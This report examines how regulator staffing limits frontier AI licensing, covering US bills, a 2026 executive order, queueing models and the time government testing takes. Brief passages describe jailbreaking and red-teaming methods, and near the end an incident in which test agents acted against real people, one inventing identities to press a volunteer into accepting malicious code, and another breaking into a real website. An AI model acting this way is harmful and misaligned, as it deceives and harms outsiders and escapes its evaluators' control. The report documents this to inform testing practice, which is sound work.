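# Regulator staffing and review capacity as a limit on the pace of frontier AI approvals

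## What a frontier AI licence is and where review capacity enters

Under frontier AI licensing, a developer needs the government's permission before it may train, use or release one of the most capable AI models of the day. No US federal law requires such permission, but by December 2026 the idea had reached Congress, and some observers held that the executive branch was already licensing models in practice. Before a government can give permission, evaluators have to examine the model or the plan for it. They must be technically qualified to test a model's dangerous capabilities and the safeguards around them, and an agency can employ only as many as it can find and pay. How much a shortage of evaluators would limit the pace of AI depends largely on what the agency does when it falls behind. Agencies that review drugs, patents and nuclear reactors have faced the same problem for decades.

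A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time. A model that qualifies this year may therefore no longer qualify next year, as the Center for American Progress points out in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026).

In the strict sense, a licence is government permission that a developer needs to lawfully train, use or release a model. The nearest familiar case is new medicines, which a manufacturer may not sell until a regulator has reviewed the evidence and approved them. Governments also have looser instruments, under which a shortage of reviewers matters less to the developer.

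Under voluntary testing, a company gives government evaluators access to a model before release and they tell it what they find, but the company decides whether to release the model and need not wait for them to finish. Disclosure laws require a developer to publish or report certain information but not to wait for a response, so even if officials take a year to read the reports, they don't delay a release. California, New York and Illinois have enacted disclosure laws covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

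A government can also give itself the power to stop a model after its release. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced by Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran in July 2026, would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical means to throttle, suspend or shut them down (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI*, 2026). The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies (Roll Call, *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). Under such a law, a dangerous model keeps running if there are too few officials to notice the danger and act on it. Licensing can instead keep a model off the market merely because nobody has reviewed it yet.

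CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that OpenAI once advocated licences for powerful frontier models. Policymakers later converged on a milder approach, in which developers publish safety frameworks that set out how they will assess and limit the dangers of their own models.

### Before training, before internal use or before release

A law could require permission before a developer starts to train a model. Reviewers would then have no model to test and could judge only the developer's plans for computing power and security, and its forecast of what the model will be able to do. A delay at this stage would delay the development of the capability itself. Such a law would also have to define training. The July text of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting the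 original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other substantial modification. A developer might therefore cross the threshold by modifying an existing model months after the original run ended.

Permission before internal use would apply once the model exists but before the company's own staff use it, for instance to write code or do research towards the next model. Evaluators can then test the model itself. A delay still slows development to the extent that the company's research relies on its newest model.

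If a developer needs permission only to release a model, a long review queue would delay customers' access to it. The developer would lose revenue and perhaps its lead over a competitor, but it could meanwhile use the model internally and train the successor. The queue would slow development only indirectly, because the developer would have less income and learn less from users. How much a slow regulator would slow AI therefore depends on which of these activities needs permission.

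### What happens when the agency falls behind

Review capacity is the number of reviews of a given depth that an agency can finish in a year. Suppose an agency can finish twelve thorough reviews a year and developers file eighteen applications each year. If the agency makes applicants wait, its backlog, the applications received but not yet decided, grows to six after one year and twelve after two. A new applicant would then wait a year for its review to start. The agency could instead review all eighteen by giving each two-thirds of the staff time, which means running fewer tests or relying more on the developer's own. Or it could send six applications to third-party assessors, private bodies that the government licenses or accepts to evaluate models or audit developers.

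Which of these an agency chooses depends partly on the default rule, which determines what happens by law if the agency has not decided. The rule may require the applicant to wait for a decision, however long it takes, or allow the applicant to proceed, usually once a fixed review deadline has passed. Lawyers call the second arrangement deemed approval.

A staff shortage has opposite effects under the two rules. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on a proposed federal framework, says that a testing requirement "binds in proportion to CAISI's capacity". (The Commerce Department's model-testing centre was called CAISI from 2025 until autumn 2026 and is now CAISSI.) The commentary concludes that the requirement would have real force only once the centre had the staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. That is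 right if developers may release a model when nobody is available to test it. If they must wait for approval, having too few evaluators would make the requirement more restrictive, and having none would amount to a ban.

Delegating assessment also has drawbacks. The framework under discussion assumed a private assessor industry, which somebody would have to build from scratch. With only about five frontier laboratories to cover, the Institute for Security and Technology thought government-run assessment could be faster and more independent. Delegation would also still leave the agency with work to do. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would have a new Under Secretary of Commerce license "independent verification organisations" after judging each applicant's independence, test methods and plans for keeping up with the technology. The Under Secretary would also have to revoke an assessor's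 licence if technical change made its methods obsolete. Because the field moves so quickly, that requirement could reduce the supply of assessors just when developers need them.

The law also determines how many reviews are needed. Under the House bill, these organisations would assess only "very large" developers, those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds but not lower them, and would have to keep them low enough to cover the developers whose work carries catastrophic risk. The bill also covers changes to existing models. Releasing a model's weights (the numbers produced by training, which let anyone run the model) or adding a new feature can count as a "substantial modification" if it calls for a fresh assessment of catastrophic risk. If a licensing law used this test, one model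 could require several applications.

### The executive order of June 2026

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, governs federal testing of frontier models before release. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to set up a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities and a voluntary framework for early government access. The NSA's director uses the benchmark to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Under the framework, developers could give the government access to such models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other "trusted partners". The 30-day limit on government access applies before this early release to partners, not before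 the public launch. The order sets no deadline for approving or refusing a model because it provides for no such decision.

Section 3(c) adds that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for developing or releasing AI models. The order also tells the government's personnel office to expand an existing hiring route for cybersecurity specialists. Because an executive order cannot appropriate money, the order makes everything in it subject to the funds that Congress provides.

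The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), judged the scheme voluntary in form but noted that it set up extensive machinery, including a government-managed review window before release. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, goes further and calls the result de facto licensing, based on later events. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which took them off the public market. Two weeks later OpenAI held back the general release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. In early August the administration reportedly completed the voluntary framework and declined to publish it.

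This was not a licence in the strict sense, because no rule made it unlawful to release GPT-5.6 without approval. OpenAI's public statements confirm that the government asked and that the company agreed. The think tank infers that OpenAI agreed because it feared being treated like Anthropic, which is reasonable, but the statements do not confirm it. Review capacity is also hard to study in an informal system like this. While the framework stays secret, outsiders cannot tell what happens to a release if the evaluators want more than 30 days.

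The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside check. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as third-party assessors while cleared agencies still make the final decision. It acknowledges that another layer of review takes time and resources, but considers this manageable because the centres already have defence contracts, secure buildings and technical staff. The White House has since moved towards a different kind of outside reviewer. Its SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

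### The three proposals in Congress

All three proposals would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. The table follows Hashim and colleagues except where it cites the July bill.

| | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Rep. Lori Trahan |
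| Stage in early December 2026 | Just introduced | Discussion draft | Revision of a July bill |
| Who examines | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organisations |
| When | Before release | Before internal use and before release | Yearly compliance audits (July text) |
| Government's decision | Must approve each release | May block a release | May block dangerous models; no binding federal safety standards |

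Only the MONITOR Act is a licensing law in the full sense. Schiff had written in September, in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), that independent monitors inside AI companies were among the most promising ideas and that Congress should require them. Under the bill, a release could stall while waiting for a private organisation to examine the model or for officials to approve it. More assessors would shorten only the wait for an examination.

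The SAFE AI Act combines compulsory testing with a veto. This amounts to a licence only if a developer must hold a model back until the evaluators have finished. The Act's demand for staff would also follow a different pattern. Evaluators would work in standing teams inside each company, so the number needed would depend first on how many companies the law covers. One laboratory's applications would not queue behind another's, but a team could still fall behind if its company produced models faster than the team could test them. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) also lists civil penalties and an emergency authority to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger.

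The FRONTIER Act is the furthest from a licence. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Trahan introduced the first version in July, but Obernolte has not formally joined Trahan's revision. Under the July text, Commerce licenses assessors rather than models. The developer publishes its own safety framework and decides under it whether to release a model or use it internally. An outside auditor checks once a year whether the company has followed the framework, so a slow auditor would delay a report without delaying a launch.

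Neither the order nor any of the three proposals requires a licence to train a model. The SAFE AI Act comes closest. It would let CAISSI limit how fast companies' AI capabilities grow or the inputs to development, and require set levels of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues interpret this as enough authority to ban fully automated AI research. Such limits would apply to training continuously, without an application for each run, so the agency would need staff more to set limits and check compliance than to review applications.

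On staffing and funding, the proposals differ mainly in who would pay. The July FRONTIER text has developers hire their own auditors and allows them to pay those auditors if neither has a financial interest in the other. This keeps the largest part of the work off the federal payroll. The SAFE AI Act would put the evaluators on the federal payroll, but the comparison by Hashim and colleagues mentions no headcount or appropriation for them. Most of the Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months, a delay that Hashim and colleagues call the draft's biggest problem given how fast AI is developing. The Commerce Department would need some of that time to recruit.

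## What queueing theory and models of regulators predict

An agency can have a long queue even if it employs enough evaluators to decide every application. Applications come in bunches and some reviews take much longer than others, so work piles up in busy months, and evaluators cannot save idle hours from quiet months to use in busy ones. Queueing theory, the branch of probability that deals with waiting lines, gives the average wait. Its simplest models assume that every review must reach a set depth. In other models, from operations research and political science, reviewers decide when they have seen enough, and these models predict that an overloaded agency will behave differently.

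### A single review line

In a simple queueing model, applications arrive at random at a steady average rate, and one team reviews them in order of arrival. Review times follow an exponential distribution, so many reviews are short and a few are very long. Under this distribution, a review already in progress has, on average, as much time left as one that is just starting.

Let L be the average backlog and W the mean time from application to decision, in years. A new applicant finds L applications ahead on average. The team needs 1/capacity years for each of them and the same again for the newcomer, so:

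W = (L + 1) / capacity

Little's law, a general theorem about queues, supplies a second equation. The average backlog equals the arrival rate multiplied by the average time an application spends in the system, or L = arrivals × W. Substituting this into the first equation and solving for W gives:

W = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

The wait therefore depends on the agency's spare capacity. The table applies the formula to an invented agency.

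| Reviews it can finish per year | Applications per year | Utilisation | Mean time to decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 24 | 80% | 2 months |
| 30 | 27 | 90% | 4 months |
| 30 | 29 | 97% | 12 months |
| 25 | 24 | 96% | 12 months |
| 30 | 36 | 120% | Grows every year |

In this model, if an agency can review 30 applications a year, an increase from 27 applications a year to 29 triples the average time to decision. If the agency receives 24 a year, a budget cut that lowers its capacity from 30 to 25 makes the average time six times as long, even though it can still handle every application. About one in twenty applicants waits more than three times the average, which is six months when the average is two.

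If a regulator receives 36 applications a year and can review only 30, the backlog grows by six each year, and a new applicant's wait grows by about 2.4 months.

The formula gives a long-run average, which a queue close to full utilisation takes a very long time to reach. A new regulator working near its limit would therefore have shorter waits in its early years than the formula predicts. If the agency opened with no backlog and received 29 applications a year, the mean time to decision would be about two and a half months after one year and five months after five years, and would take decades to approach twelve months.

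### Parallel teams, priority lanes and uneven reviews

Real agencies have several teams. If three teams, each able to finish ten reviews a year, share one queue, the mean time to decision is about 2.5 months at 24 applications a year and 12.5 months at 29. A smaller team takes longer on each review than one large team would, but the wait rises just as steeply as applications approach the limit of 30 a year.

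Separate queues are much slower, because one team may sit idle while another has a backlog. If each team serves only its own eight applicants a year, the formula gives 1/(10 − 8) years, or six months. The SAFE AI Act's plan for standing evaluators inside each company would have this drawback unless evaluators could move between companies. Teams that specialise in, say, biological or cyber risks have the same problem.

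A priority lane moves waiting time from some applicants to others. Virtamo's *Queueing Theory / Priority queues* presents Kleinrock's conservation theorem, under which the average waits of the different classes, each weighted by its share of the workload, add up to a constant. At the agency with 24 applications and a capacity of 30, applicants wait about 49 days for a review to start. If six of the 24 go into a fast lane, they wait about 12 days and the other eighteen about 61. But the average across all applicants falls if the fast lane takes the shorter reviews, as Virtamo notes. An agency that put minor updates first would therefore lower its average wait while making developers wait longer for decisions on entirely new models.

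Less variable review times would help everyone. In 1961 the mathematician John Kingman published an approximation that works for almost any pattern of arrivals and review times:

wait before review ≈ utilisation / (1 − utilisation) × variability × mean review time

The variability term is the average of two squared ratios, each a standard deviation divided by its mean, one for the gaps between applications and one for the review times. In the single-line model the term equals 1, so at 80% utilisation an applicant waits four review lengths, or 49 days, before a review of about 12 days. If every review took exactly 12 days, the variability term would drop to one half and the wait to 24 days. A standard set of tests would shorten waits by making review times more uniform. Waits would grow if developers rushed to answer each other's launches, because their applications would arrive in clusters.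 Even with identical reviews, the first term grows without limit as utilisation nears 100%.

### A constant delay and a capacity ceiling

Suppose a developer finishes a model every four months and each review takes six months, but the agency has enough teams to start each review as soon as the model is finished. The developer still releases a model every four months, and review delays each one by the same six months.

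Limited review capacity caps the number of releases but not the capability of the models released. An agency that can finish only 30 reviews a year allows at most 30 releases, however many models developers complete. If developers file more than 30 applications a year, the wait for approval lengthens until they file fewer. Developers short of review slots would probably drop minor versions first and keep the slots for the models with the largest improvements, so 30 releases might bring customers nearly as much progress as 36.

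A constant delay can also reduce how often new models appear if the developer cannot start the next step without permission. For example, a laboratory might take eight months to build each model and rely on the previous model to do it. If it needs a licence for internal use and the review takes four months, the cycle lengthens to twelve months and the laboratory produces a third fewer generations over the same period. If it needs a licence only for release, the cycle stays at eight months.

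### New hires and applicants' adaptation

Hiring more evaluators can lengthen the queue at first, because experienced staff have to train them. In *Protection without Capture*, a mathematical study of agencies that approve products, Carpenter (2004) points out that new officials must learn the histories of firms and cases, and that those who leave take that knowledge with them. Suppose ten evaluators finish 30 reviews a year and the agency hires five more, each of whom takes up a third of a colleague's time for six months. Capacity falls to 25 reviews a year during the training, then rises to 45. An agency can easily absorb the loss of two or three reviews if it hires before it has a backlog, but high turnover would make the loss permanent.

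Applicants would also change their behaviour. A developer might bundle two versions of a model into one application. If each pair takes twice as long to review as a single model, replacing 24 ordinary applications a year with 12 double-sized ones raises the mean time to decision from two months to four, because the work arrives in larger lumps. If the versions are so similar that a pair takes only a quarter longer than one model, the mean time falls from two months to one.

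A developer could split a large upgrade into steps, each too small to need an application. The July text of the FRONTIER Act limits one form of splitting by counting later fine-tuning towards its computing threshold. Splitting shortens the queue if it succeeds, because the agency examines fewer of the changes, but lengthens it if every step needs its own application.

Long waits also give developers a reason to file before a model is finished, to secure a place in line. Evaluators may then have to test the unfinished model and retest it later. If one review in six ended with a request to file again, 24 new applications a year would generate almost 29 reviews. At a capacity of 30 reviews a year, each pass through the queue would take ten months instead of two.

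Other applicants would give up. A developer whose model has waited a year may withdraw it in favour of a successor. Withdrawals keep the backlog from growing forever, but they largely waste any time evaluators have already spent on the old model. Developers may also build less. Carpenter notes that drug companies develop fewer drugs, and more slowly, when the regulator becomes stricter.

### When reviewers choose how long to test

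The calculations so far treat a review as a fixed amount of work, but testing a frontier model has no natural end, since evaluators can always try another attack on its safeguards. *Operations Systems with Discretionary Task Completion* (Hopp, Iravani and Yuen, 2007) models this kind of work, with one or two workers who decide how long to spend on each task. Organisations normally cope with uneven demand by keeping spare capacity, holding stock or making customers wait. Workers who can decide when a task is finished can also lower its quality.

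Shortening reviews can greatly reduce delays. If the agency with 36 applications and a capacity of 30 cuts the time per review by a third, its capacity rises to 45 and the mean time to decision settles at about six weeks. The mean was two months when the agency received 24 applications and reviewed each in full.

Hopp and colleagues also found that adding capacity can increase congestion. Reviewers with more time may use it to examine each case more thoroughly, so the line may not get shorter. Sharing a queue between workers helps less than in the fixed-depth model, because a busy worker can already catch up by finishing tasks sooner. This weakens the waiting-time argument against separate teams inside each company.

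*Diagnostic Accuracy Under Congestion* (Alizamir, de Véricourt and Sun, 2013) examines how much testing a reviewer should give up when others are waiting. The reviewer runs a series of imperfect tests to sort customers into two types, and should continue only while the estimated probability that a customer is of a given type lies within a certain interval. For example, an evaluator with no queue might keep testing an AI system as long as the chance that it is dangerous lies between 2% and 60%. With a long queue, the interval might narrow to between 10% and 40%, so the evaluator would approve some systems and refuse others on weaker evidence. In the paper's analysis, overload therefore causes both wrong approvals and wrong refusals, and sometimes the best choice is to decide against the test results.

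People do not follow this rule well. *Mismanaging Diagnostic Accuracy Under Congestion* (Kremer and de Véricourt, 2023) found that participants in laboratory experiments stopped testing too early when few customers were waiting and too late when many were. This led to lower accuracy and higher congestion costs than the best strategy would have produced. An overloaded agency might therefore shorten its reviews by less than the theory recommends and build up a backlog.

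### A regulator that protects its reputation

Carpenter attributes delay instead to the value of waiting for more information. His model, which he applies mainly to the US Food and Drug Administration, describes a regulator that learns about a product's danger from a noisy stream of test results. Approving the product benefits the regulator, more so when public demand is higher, but damages its reputation if the product harms people. Carpenter assumes that a recall cannot repair that damage because it reveals the mistake.

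The regulator approves a product once its estimated danger falls to a barrier:

barrier = δA − (S² / 2σ²) × F″

Here A is the payoff from approval and δ is the rate at which the regulator discounts the future. The second part is the value of waiting, which depends on the remaining uncertainty S, the noise in the test results σ, and the curvature F″ of the value of keeping the review open. As evidence accumulates, S shrinks and the barrier rises towards δA, so the regulator is strictest at the start and very quick approvals are rare. Some products never reach the barrier, and the regulator in effect rejects them without ever issuing a rejection.

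In a simplified case with a fixed barrier, the expected time to approval is 1/(δA − danger), where δA is the most danger the regulator will accept. The formula resembles the queueing one, but the wait depends on how far the product's danger falls below that limit. A product just under the limit waits longest, even at an agency with no backlog. Frequent applicants wait less than newcomers because the regulator is less uncertain about them. Up to a point, this holds even for a familiar firm with a poor safety record.

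In the model, products arrive at a constant rate and the regulator has no staff limit, so it can study any number at once and no queue forms. A surge of applications matters only if it changes the payoff from approval. If several similar products were on the way, the payoff from approving the current one would fall and its approval would slow. If customers and developers angry about delays put pressure on the regulator, the payoff would rise and the regulator would accept a higher estimated danger. An AI agency that behaved like this would not lower its standards because of a backlog alone, but it might do so under lobbying.

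### An agency that cannot carry out the law

In *Bureaucratic Capacity, Delegation, and Political Reform*, the political scientists Huber and McCarty (2004) use "capacity" in a different sense, to mean an official's ability to achieve the intended result. Their companion chapter, *Bureaucratic Capacity and Legislative Performance*, models a legislature that defines a range of lawful outcomes and an official who aims for a particular outcome but misses by a random error. The official risks a penalty if the actual outcome falls outside the lawful range.

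A competent official can avoid the penalty by aiming inside the range, but an incompetent one has less reason to try because they may miss anyway. When the expected penalty is fairly small, how far a law can pull the official from a preferred policy is proportional to the penalty divided by the largest possible error, so doubling that error halves the law's influence. Huber and McCarty (2004) conclude that legislators facing a weak bureaucracy have to grant it more freedom and gain less from passing new laws. They add that politicians in this position have little incentive to reform the bureaucracy.

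Overload fits this model if it makes an agency less able to control its results. If a law required thorough cyber and biological testing within 90 days and the agency could manage only one of the two, its evaluators would break the law whatever they did, so they might as well follow their own priorities. Some applicants would get quick approvals and others long delays, with little connection to what Congress wrote.

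Politicians also decide how much an agency can spend on testing. Ting (2017) models a politician who limits both a programme's testing budget and the number of people it serves. In the model, politicians who favour barely qualified applicants spend less per person than those who favour highly qualified ones, and their programmes make more errors. A small testing budget may therefore reflect a preference for leniency.

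### Telling the models apart

The models disagree about what happens when the workload or the staff changes.

| Model | If applications surge | If the agency doubles its trained staff |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-depth queue | Waits lengthen and hours per review stay the same | Waits fall sharply if the agency was near its limit |
| Reviewers choose the depth | Hours per review fall and errors increase | Hours per review rise and waits may barely fall |
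| Regulator protects its reputation | Little changes unless public demand does | Little changes unless evaluators learn faster |
| Agency lacks control over results | Decisions stray further from the law | Decisions move closer to the law |

If waiting times stay steady during a surge in applications, they don't show whether the agency had spare capacity or did shallower reviews. Records of the hours and tests spent on each application would distinguish the two. Researchers could test the reputation model by comparing applications filed in the same month. If borderline AI models from unfamiliar developers waited much longer than others that needed the same amount of testing, the queue would not explain the difference.

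The cleanest evidence on how workload affects reviewers' decisions comes from cases assigned by chance to busy and less busy reviewers. Researchers have studied patent examiners and judges this way. A frontier AI agency with a few dozen applications a year would have far fewer cases to compare. Its worst errors might also take years to appear, though a fall in testing hours per model would be visible within months.

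## What government testing of frontier models takes in days and staff

How long applicants would wait for a frontier licence depends first on how much work one review takes. The best guide is the voluntary testing done by CAISI in the United States and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (October 2024) sets out three tiers of testing. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and a report. If the results show a worrying gain in ability, evaluators add one to two weeks of manual work, such as devising new attacks and reading individual answers. A large jump leads to several weeks of intensive testing by experts. If "several" means four, a model that went through every tier in turn would take six to eight weeks. The institute called the tiers a work in progress, so these figures are closer to a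 plan than to measurements.

### The steps of an evaluation

Testing starts with an agreement that gives the evaluators access. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that UK AISI cannot compel a company to share a model and relies on goodwill. In May 2026 CAISI, which is part of the federal standards agency NIST, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (NIST, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). Lawyers and officials can settle such terms once per company, long before a particular model is ready.

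The terms of access determine what evaluators can find. UK AISI asks for a "helpful only" version of the model, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests, and for the ability to switch off other safeguards and fine-tune the model. It also asks for regular technical talks with the company's staff and guarantees that the company will not log the tests. A licensing law could require these terms so that the agency would not have to negotiate them.

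Security engineers then prepare an environment to run the model. UK AISI divides its staff into groups that see only the information they need, and uses a code name for each company and each test. CAISI's agreements allow testing in classified facilities, which only people with security clearances can enter. Most of this work can be done in advance, but engineers must still connect each new model and check what it can access.

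Building good tests takes scarce experts, but they can do nearly all of the work before the model arrives. Specialists in biology or computer security write the tasks and marking schemes, and UK AISI records how humans and older models perform so that it can compare the new model with them. The institute at first adapted public hacking puzzles. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that it then built "cyber ranges", simulated computer networks with realistic layouts and defensive software, because the puzzles were too simple and rarely included anyone watching for an intruder. The institute also reviews and approves its methods and a draft report before it receives the model.

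Once evaluators have the model, they try to draw out its full ability by varying the prompts and settings, giving it software tools, and sometimes training it further on the kind of task being tested. This takes skilled machine-learning engineers, and if they stop too soon they will underestimate what the model can do. UK AISI acknowledged in 2024 that it was a long way from matching what a determined attacker could get out of a system. Evaluators can prepare a protocol beforehand, or do most of the work on a "proxy", an earlier model that resembles the final one, though nobody has established how similar the two must be.

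The automated runs mainly need computing power. A second model marks the answers using the experts' marking scheme, and evaluators compare its marks with those of human experts.

In red-teaming, by contrast, experts spend hours with the model trying to extract dangerous help or defeat its safeguards. This takes so much effort that UK AISI usually tried each scenario only once. Studies of human users take longer still. Researchers give people a task, such as a harmless stand-in for a step in making a weapon, and compare those who have the model with those who have only existing tools such as internet search. UK AISI considers such studies too slow to run in every field.

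Finally, evaluators interpret the results, check them and report to the developer, ideally before release.

| Step | What it needs most | What can be done before the final model arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Access agreement | Lawyers and officials | Nearly everything |
| Secure set-up | Security engineers | Most of it |
| Building tests | Subject experts | Nearly everything |
| Drawing out full ability | Machine-learning engineers | The protocol, and trials on a proxy |
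| Automated runs | Computing | Comparison runs on older models |
| Red-teaming | Expert attackers | Practice on earlier models |
| Human studies | Study designers and participants | Design and recruitment |
| Analysis and report | Experienced evaluators | A draft report |

An agency could shorten the wait after an application arrives by building tests in months when it has few models to review. Once it had the model, it would still need machine-learning engineers, red-teamers and analysts, and a shortage of any of them would delay the decision even if the agency had unlimited computing power.

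### How long past tests took

The British and American institutes published joint pre-deployment evaluations of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 19 November 2024 and OpenAI's o1 on 18 December 2024, according to AISI. Anthropic had released its model four weeks earlier, on 22 October, and OpenAI had released o1 about two weeks earlier, on 5 December.

Better dates exist for 2025 and 2026. Those in the table come from CAISI (2026), OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the news site The Decoder's account of a UK AISI test, and METR, a non-profit that measures what models can do without human help. A universal jailbreak is a method of getting past a model's safeguards that works on many different harmful requests.

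| Model | Tester | When | Recorded time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | METR | Summer 2025 | Access began four weeks before release |
| GPT-5.5 | UK AISI | Spring 2026 | Six hours to develop one universal jailbreak |
| GPT-5.6 | Four private red-teaming organisations | From 3 June 2026 | More than a month |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | 16 June to 8 July 2026 | 22 days from release to completed assessment |

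Most of these figures show the time testers were given rather than the time they needed. METR had four weeks with GPT-5 because OpenAI gave it access four weeks before launch. The GLM-5.2 assessment comes closest to showing an agency's own pace, because the Chinese company Z.ai had published the model's weights, so CAISI needed no agreement and had no launch date to meet. The 22 days may still include time before the work started. The 21-page report (CAISI, 2026) gives Z.ai's market value on 17 July, so someone was still editing it at least nine days after the assessment ended.

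Testers publish staff numbers far less often than dates. OpenAI reports that it used four red-teaming organisations, but not how many people were in them. CAISI's staff count would also understate the effort behind its tests because, as NIST notes, evaluators from other parts of government may take part. Four weeks of testing amounts to 20 person-weeks with five people and 80 with twenty, so the dates alone leave a wide range of possible staffing needs.

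NIST's announcement of 5 May 2026 is also the primary source for the often repeated total of more than 40 CAISI evaluations. If the count began with the Claude test of November 2024, the centre completed about 27 a year. That rate would be a poor estimate of how many licences it could decide, because NIST doesn't break the total down by type of work. It gives the total after a sentence that covers work before release, work after release and "other research". An automated check of a public model and a month spent on an unreleased one might each count as one evaluation.

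A licensing review would also have to end in a decision the agency could defend. In 2024, UK AISI thought the science was too immature for outside tests to certify a system as safe. None of the recorded times includes writing legal reasons for a refusal or answering a developer's objections.

### The export-control order on Mythos and Fable

The government's June 2026 interventions over Anthropic's and OpenAI's models both involved CAISI, but neither began with a shortage of evaluators.

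The export controls of 12 June barred foreigners from using Mythos and Fable. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic disputed the order but took the models offline. The company argued that the behaviour at issue was less serious than officials believed. According to the technology site Techopedia, Anthropic said that researchers could get the same results from its own Opus 4.8, from GPT-5.5 and from the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and that the work was routine defensive security research.

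Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the order. Anthropic had retrained a classifier, a filter that detects and blocks dangerous use, and CAISI had verified that it stopped the disputed technique in more than 99% of attempts. The 19 days therefore included both engineering and checking, and the public dates do not show how long each took. Testing one filter against one known technique is a much smaller job than evaluating a new model. Withdrawing models already on sale, and keeping them off the market until a fix was ready, was a policy decision.

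### GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly called the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, to warn against a public release without prior approval. The company instead began with a small group of customers. OpenAI sent names to the government and received feedback on them, Roytburg and Nolan reported. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI objected to making this kind of access process the long-term default and said it was working with the administration on a repeatable process.

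CAISI ran additional tests during the preview, while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer its questions, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given the go-ahead, and OpenAI announced that night that it would launch in two days. Techopedia dates the clearance to 8 July. The public launch on 9 July came 13 days after the preview. A White House official denied that the government had cleared anything, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that the companies decide when to release.

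The extra government testing can account for at most about 11 of the 13 days, and it is unknown how many of those the evaluators needed. Vetting customers was a separate process that required no testing of the model. OpenAI also blamed the staggered launch on the lack of a finished framework under the June executive order, whose 30-day access window was still only a plan. These accounts contain no evidence that GPT-5.6 waited because evaluators were busy with another model.

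Testers used the delay. OpenAI said on 26 June that people would spend two more weeks attacking the model's safeguards before the general launch, and the four private organisations had not finished their work. If OpenAI had launched on its original date, customers would have had the model while that testing continued.

CAISI was unusually busy in those weeks. It checked Anthropic's filter by 1 July, tested GPT-5.6 until about 7 July and completed the GLM-5.2 assessment on 8 July. If the same specialists worked on all three, some of the delay could have been time spent waiting for them, which nobody outside CAISI could see. A record of staff hours would show whether this happened, and an agency that issued licences would need one for planning.

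### A two-month pause in testing

An evaluation agency can also lose capacity suddenly when a test goes wrong. On 28 July 2026, UK AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test machine. The institute had been comparing two cyber ranges in 122 runs across seven models, which had their misuse filters turned off and access to the open internet. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 10 runs in which agents acted against real people and organisations. One agent invented online identities to press a volunteer into accepting malicious code. The volunteer refused, and the institute found no resulting harm.

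Staff stopped every related run within an hour of the alert. The institute then paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and was not ready to resume most of its testing until around 1 October, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Several of its teams spent the two months in between tightening internet controls, adding live monitoring and redesigning tests, with help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre.

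Under a licensing law, such a pause could have made developers wait. The hypothetical agency that can finish 30 reviews a year and receives 24 applications would build up a backlog of four if it stopped all reviews for two months. Its spare capacity is six reviews a year, so clearing the backlog would take another eight months.

Third-party assessors might not have been able to fill such a gap. Irregular, a private laboratory that tests models' hacking skills, paused its own evaluations that summer after a configuration error let models reach the public internet. OpenAI reported that one of them broke into a real website whose address matched the name of a fictional target. A weakness in common testing practices can halt public and private evaluations at the same time.

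### What automation saves

Evaluators have automated much of the routine work. UK AISI's open-source software Inspect runs tests and marks the answers. A newer tool, optstop, ends a test once the estimate is precise enough and uses the saved computing where results are still uncertain. AISI says two others, Inspect Scout and Transect, help staff find the important passages in long records of what an agent did. These tools reduce the cost of running a test and the hours spent reading its output.

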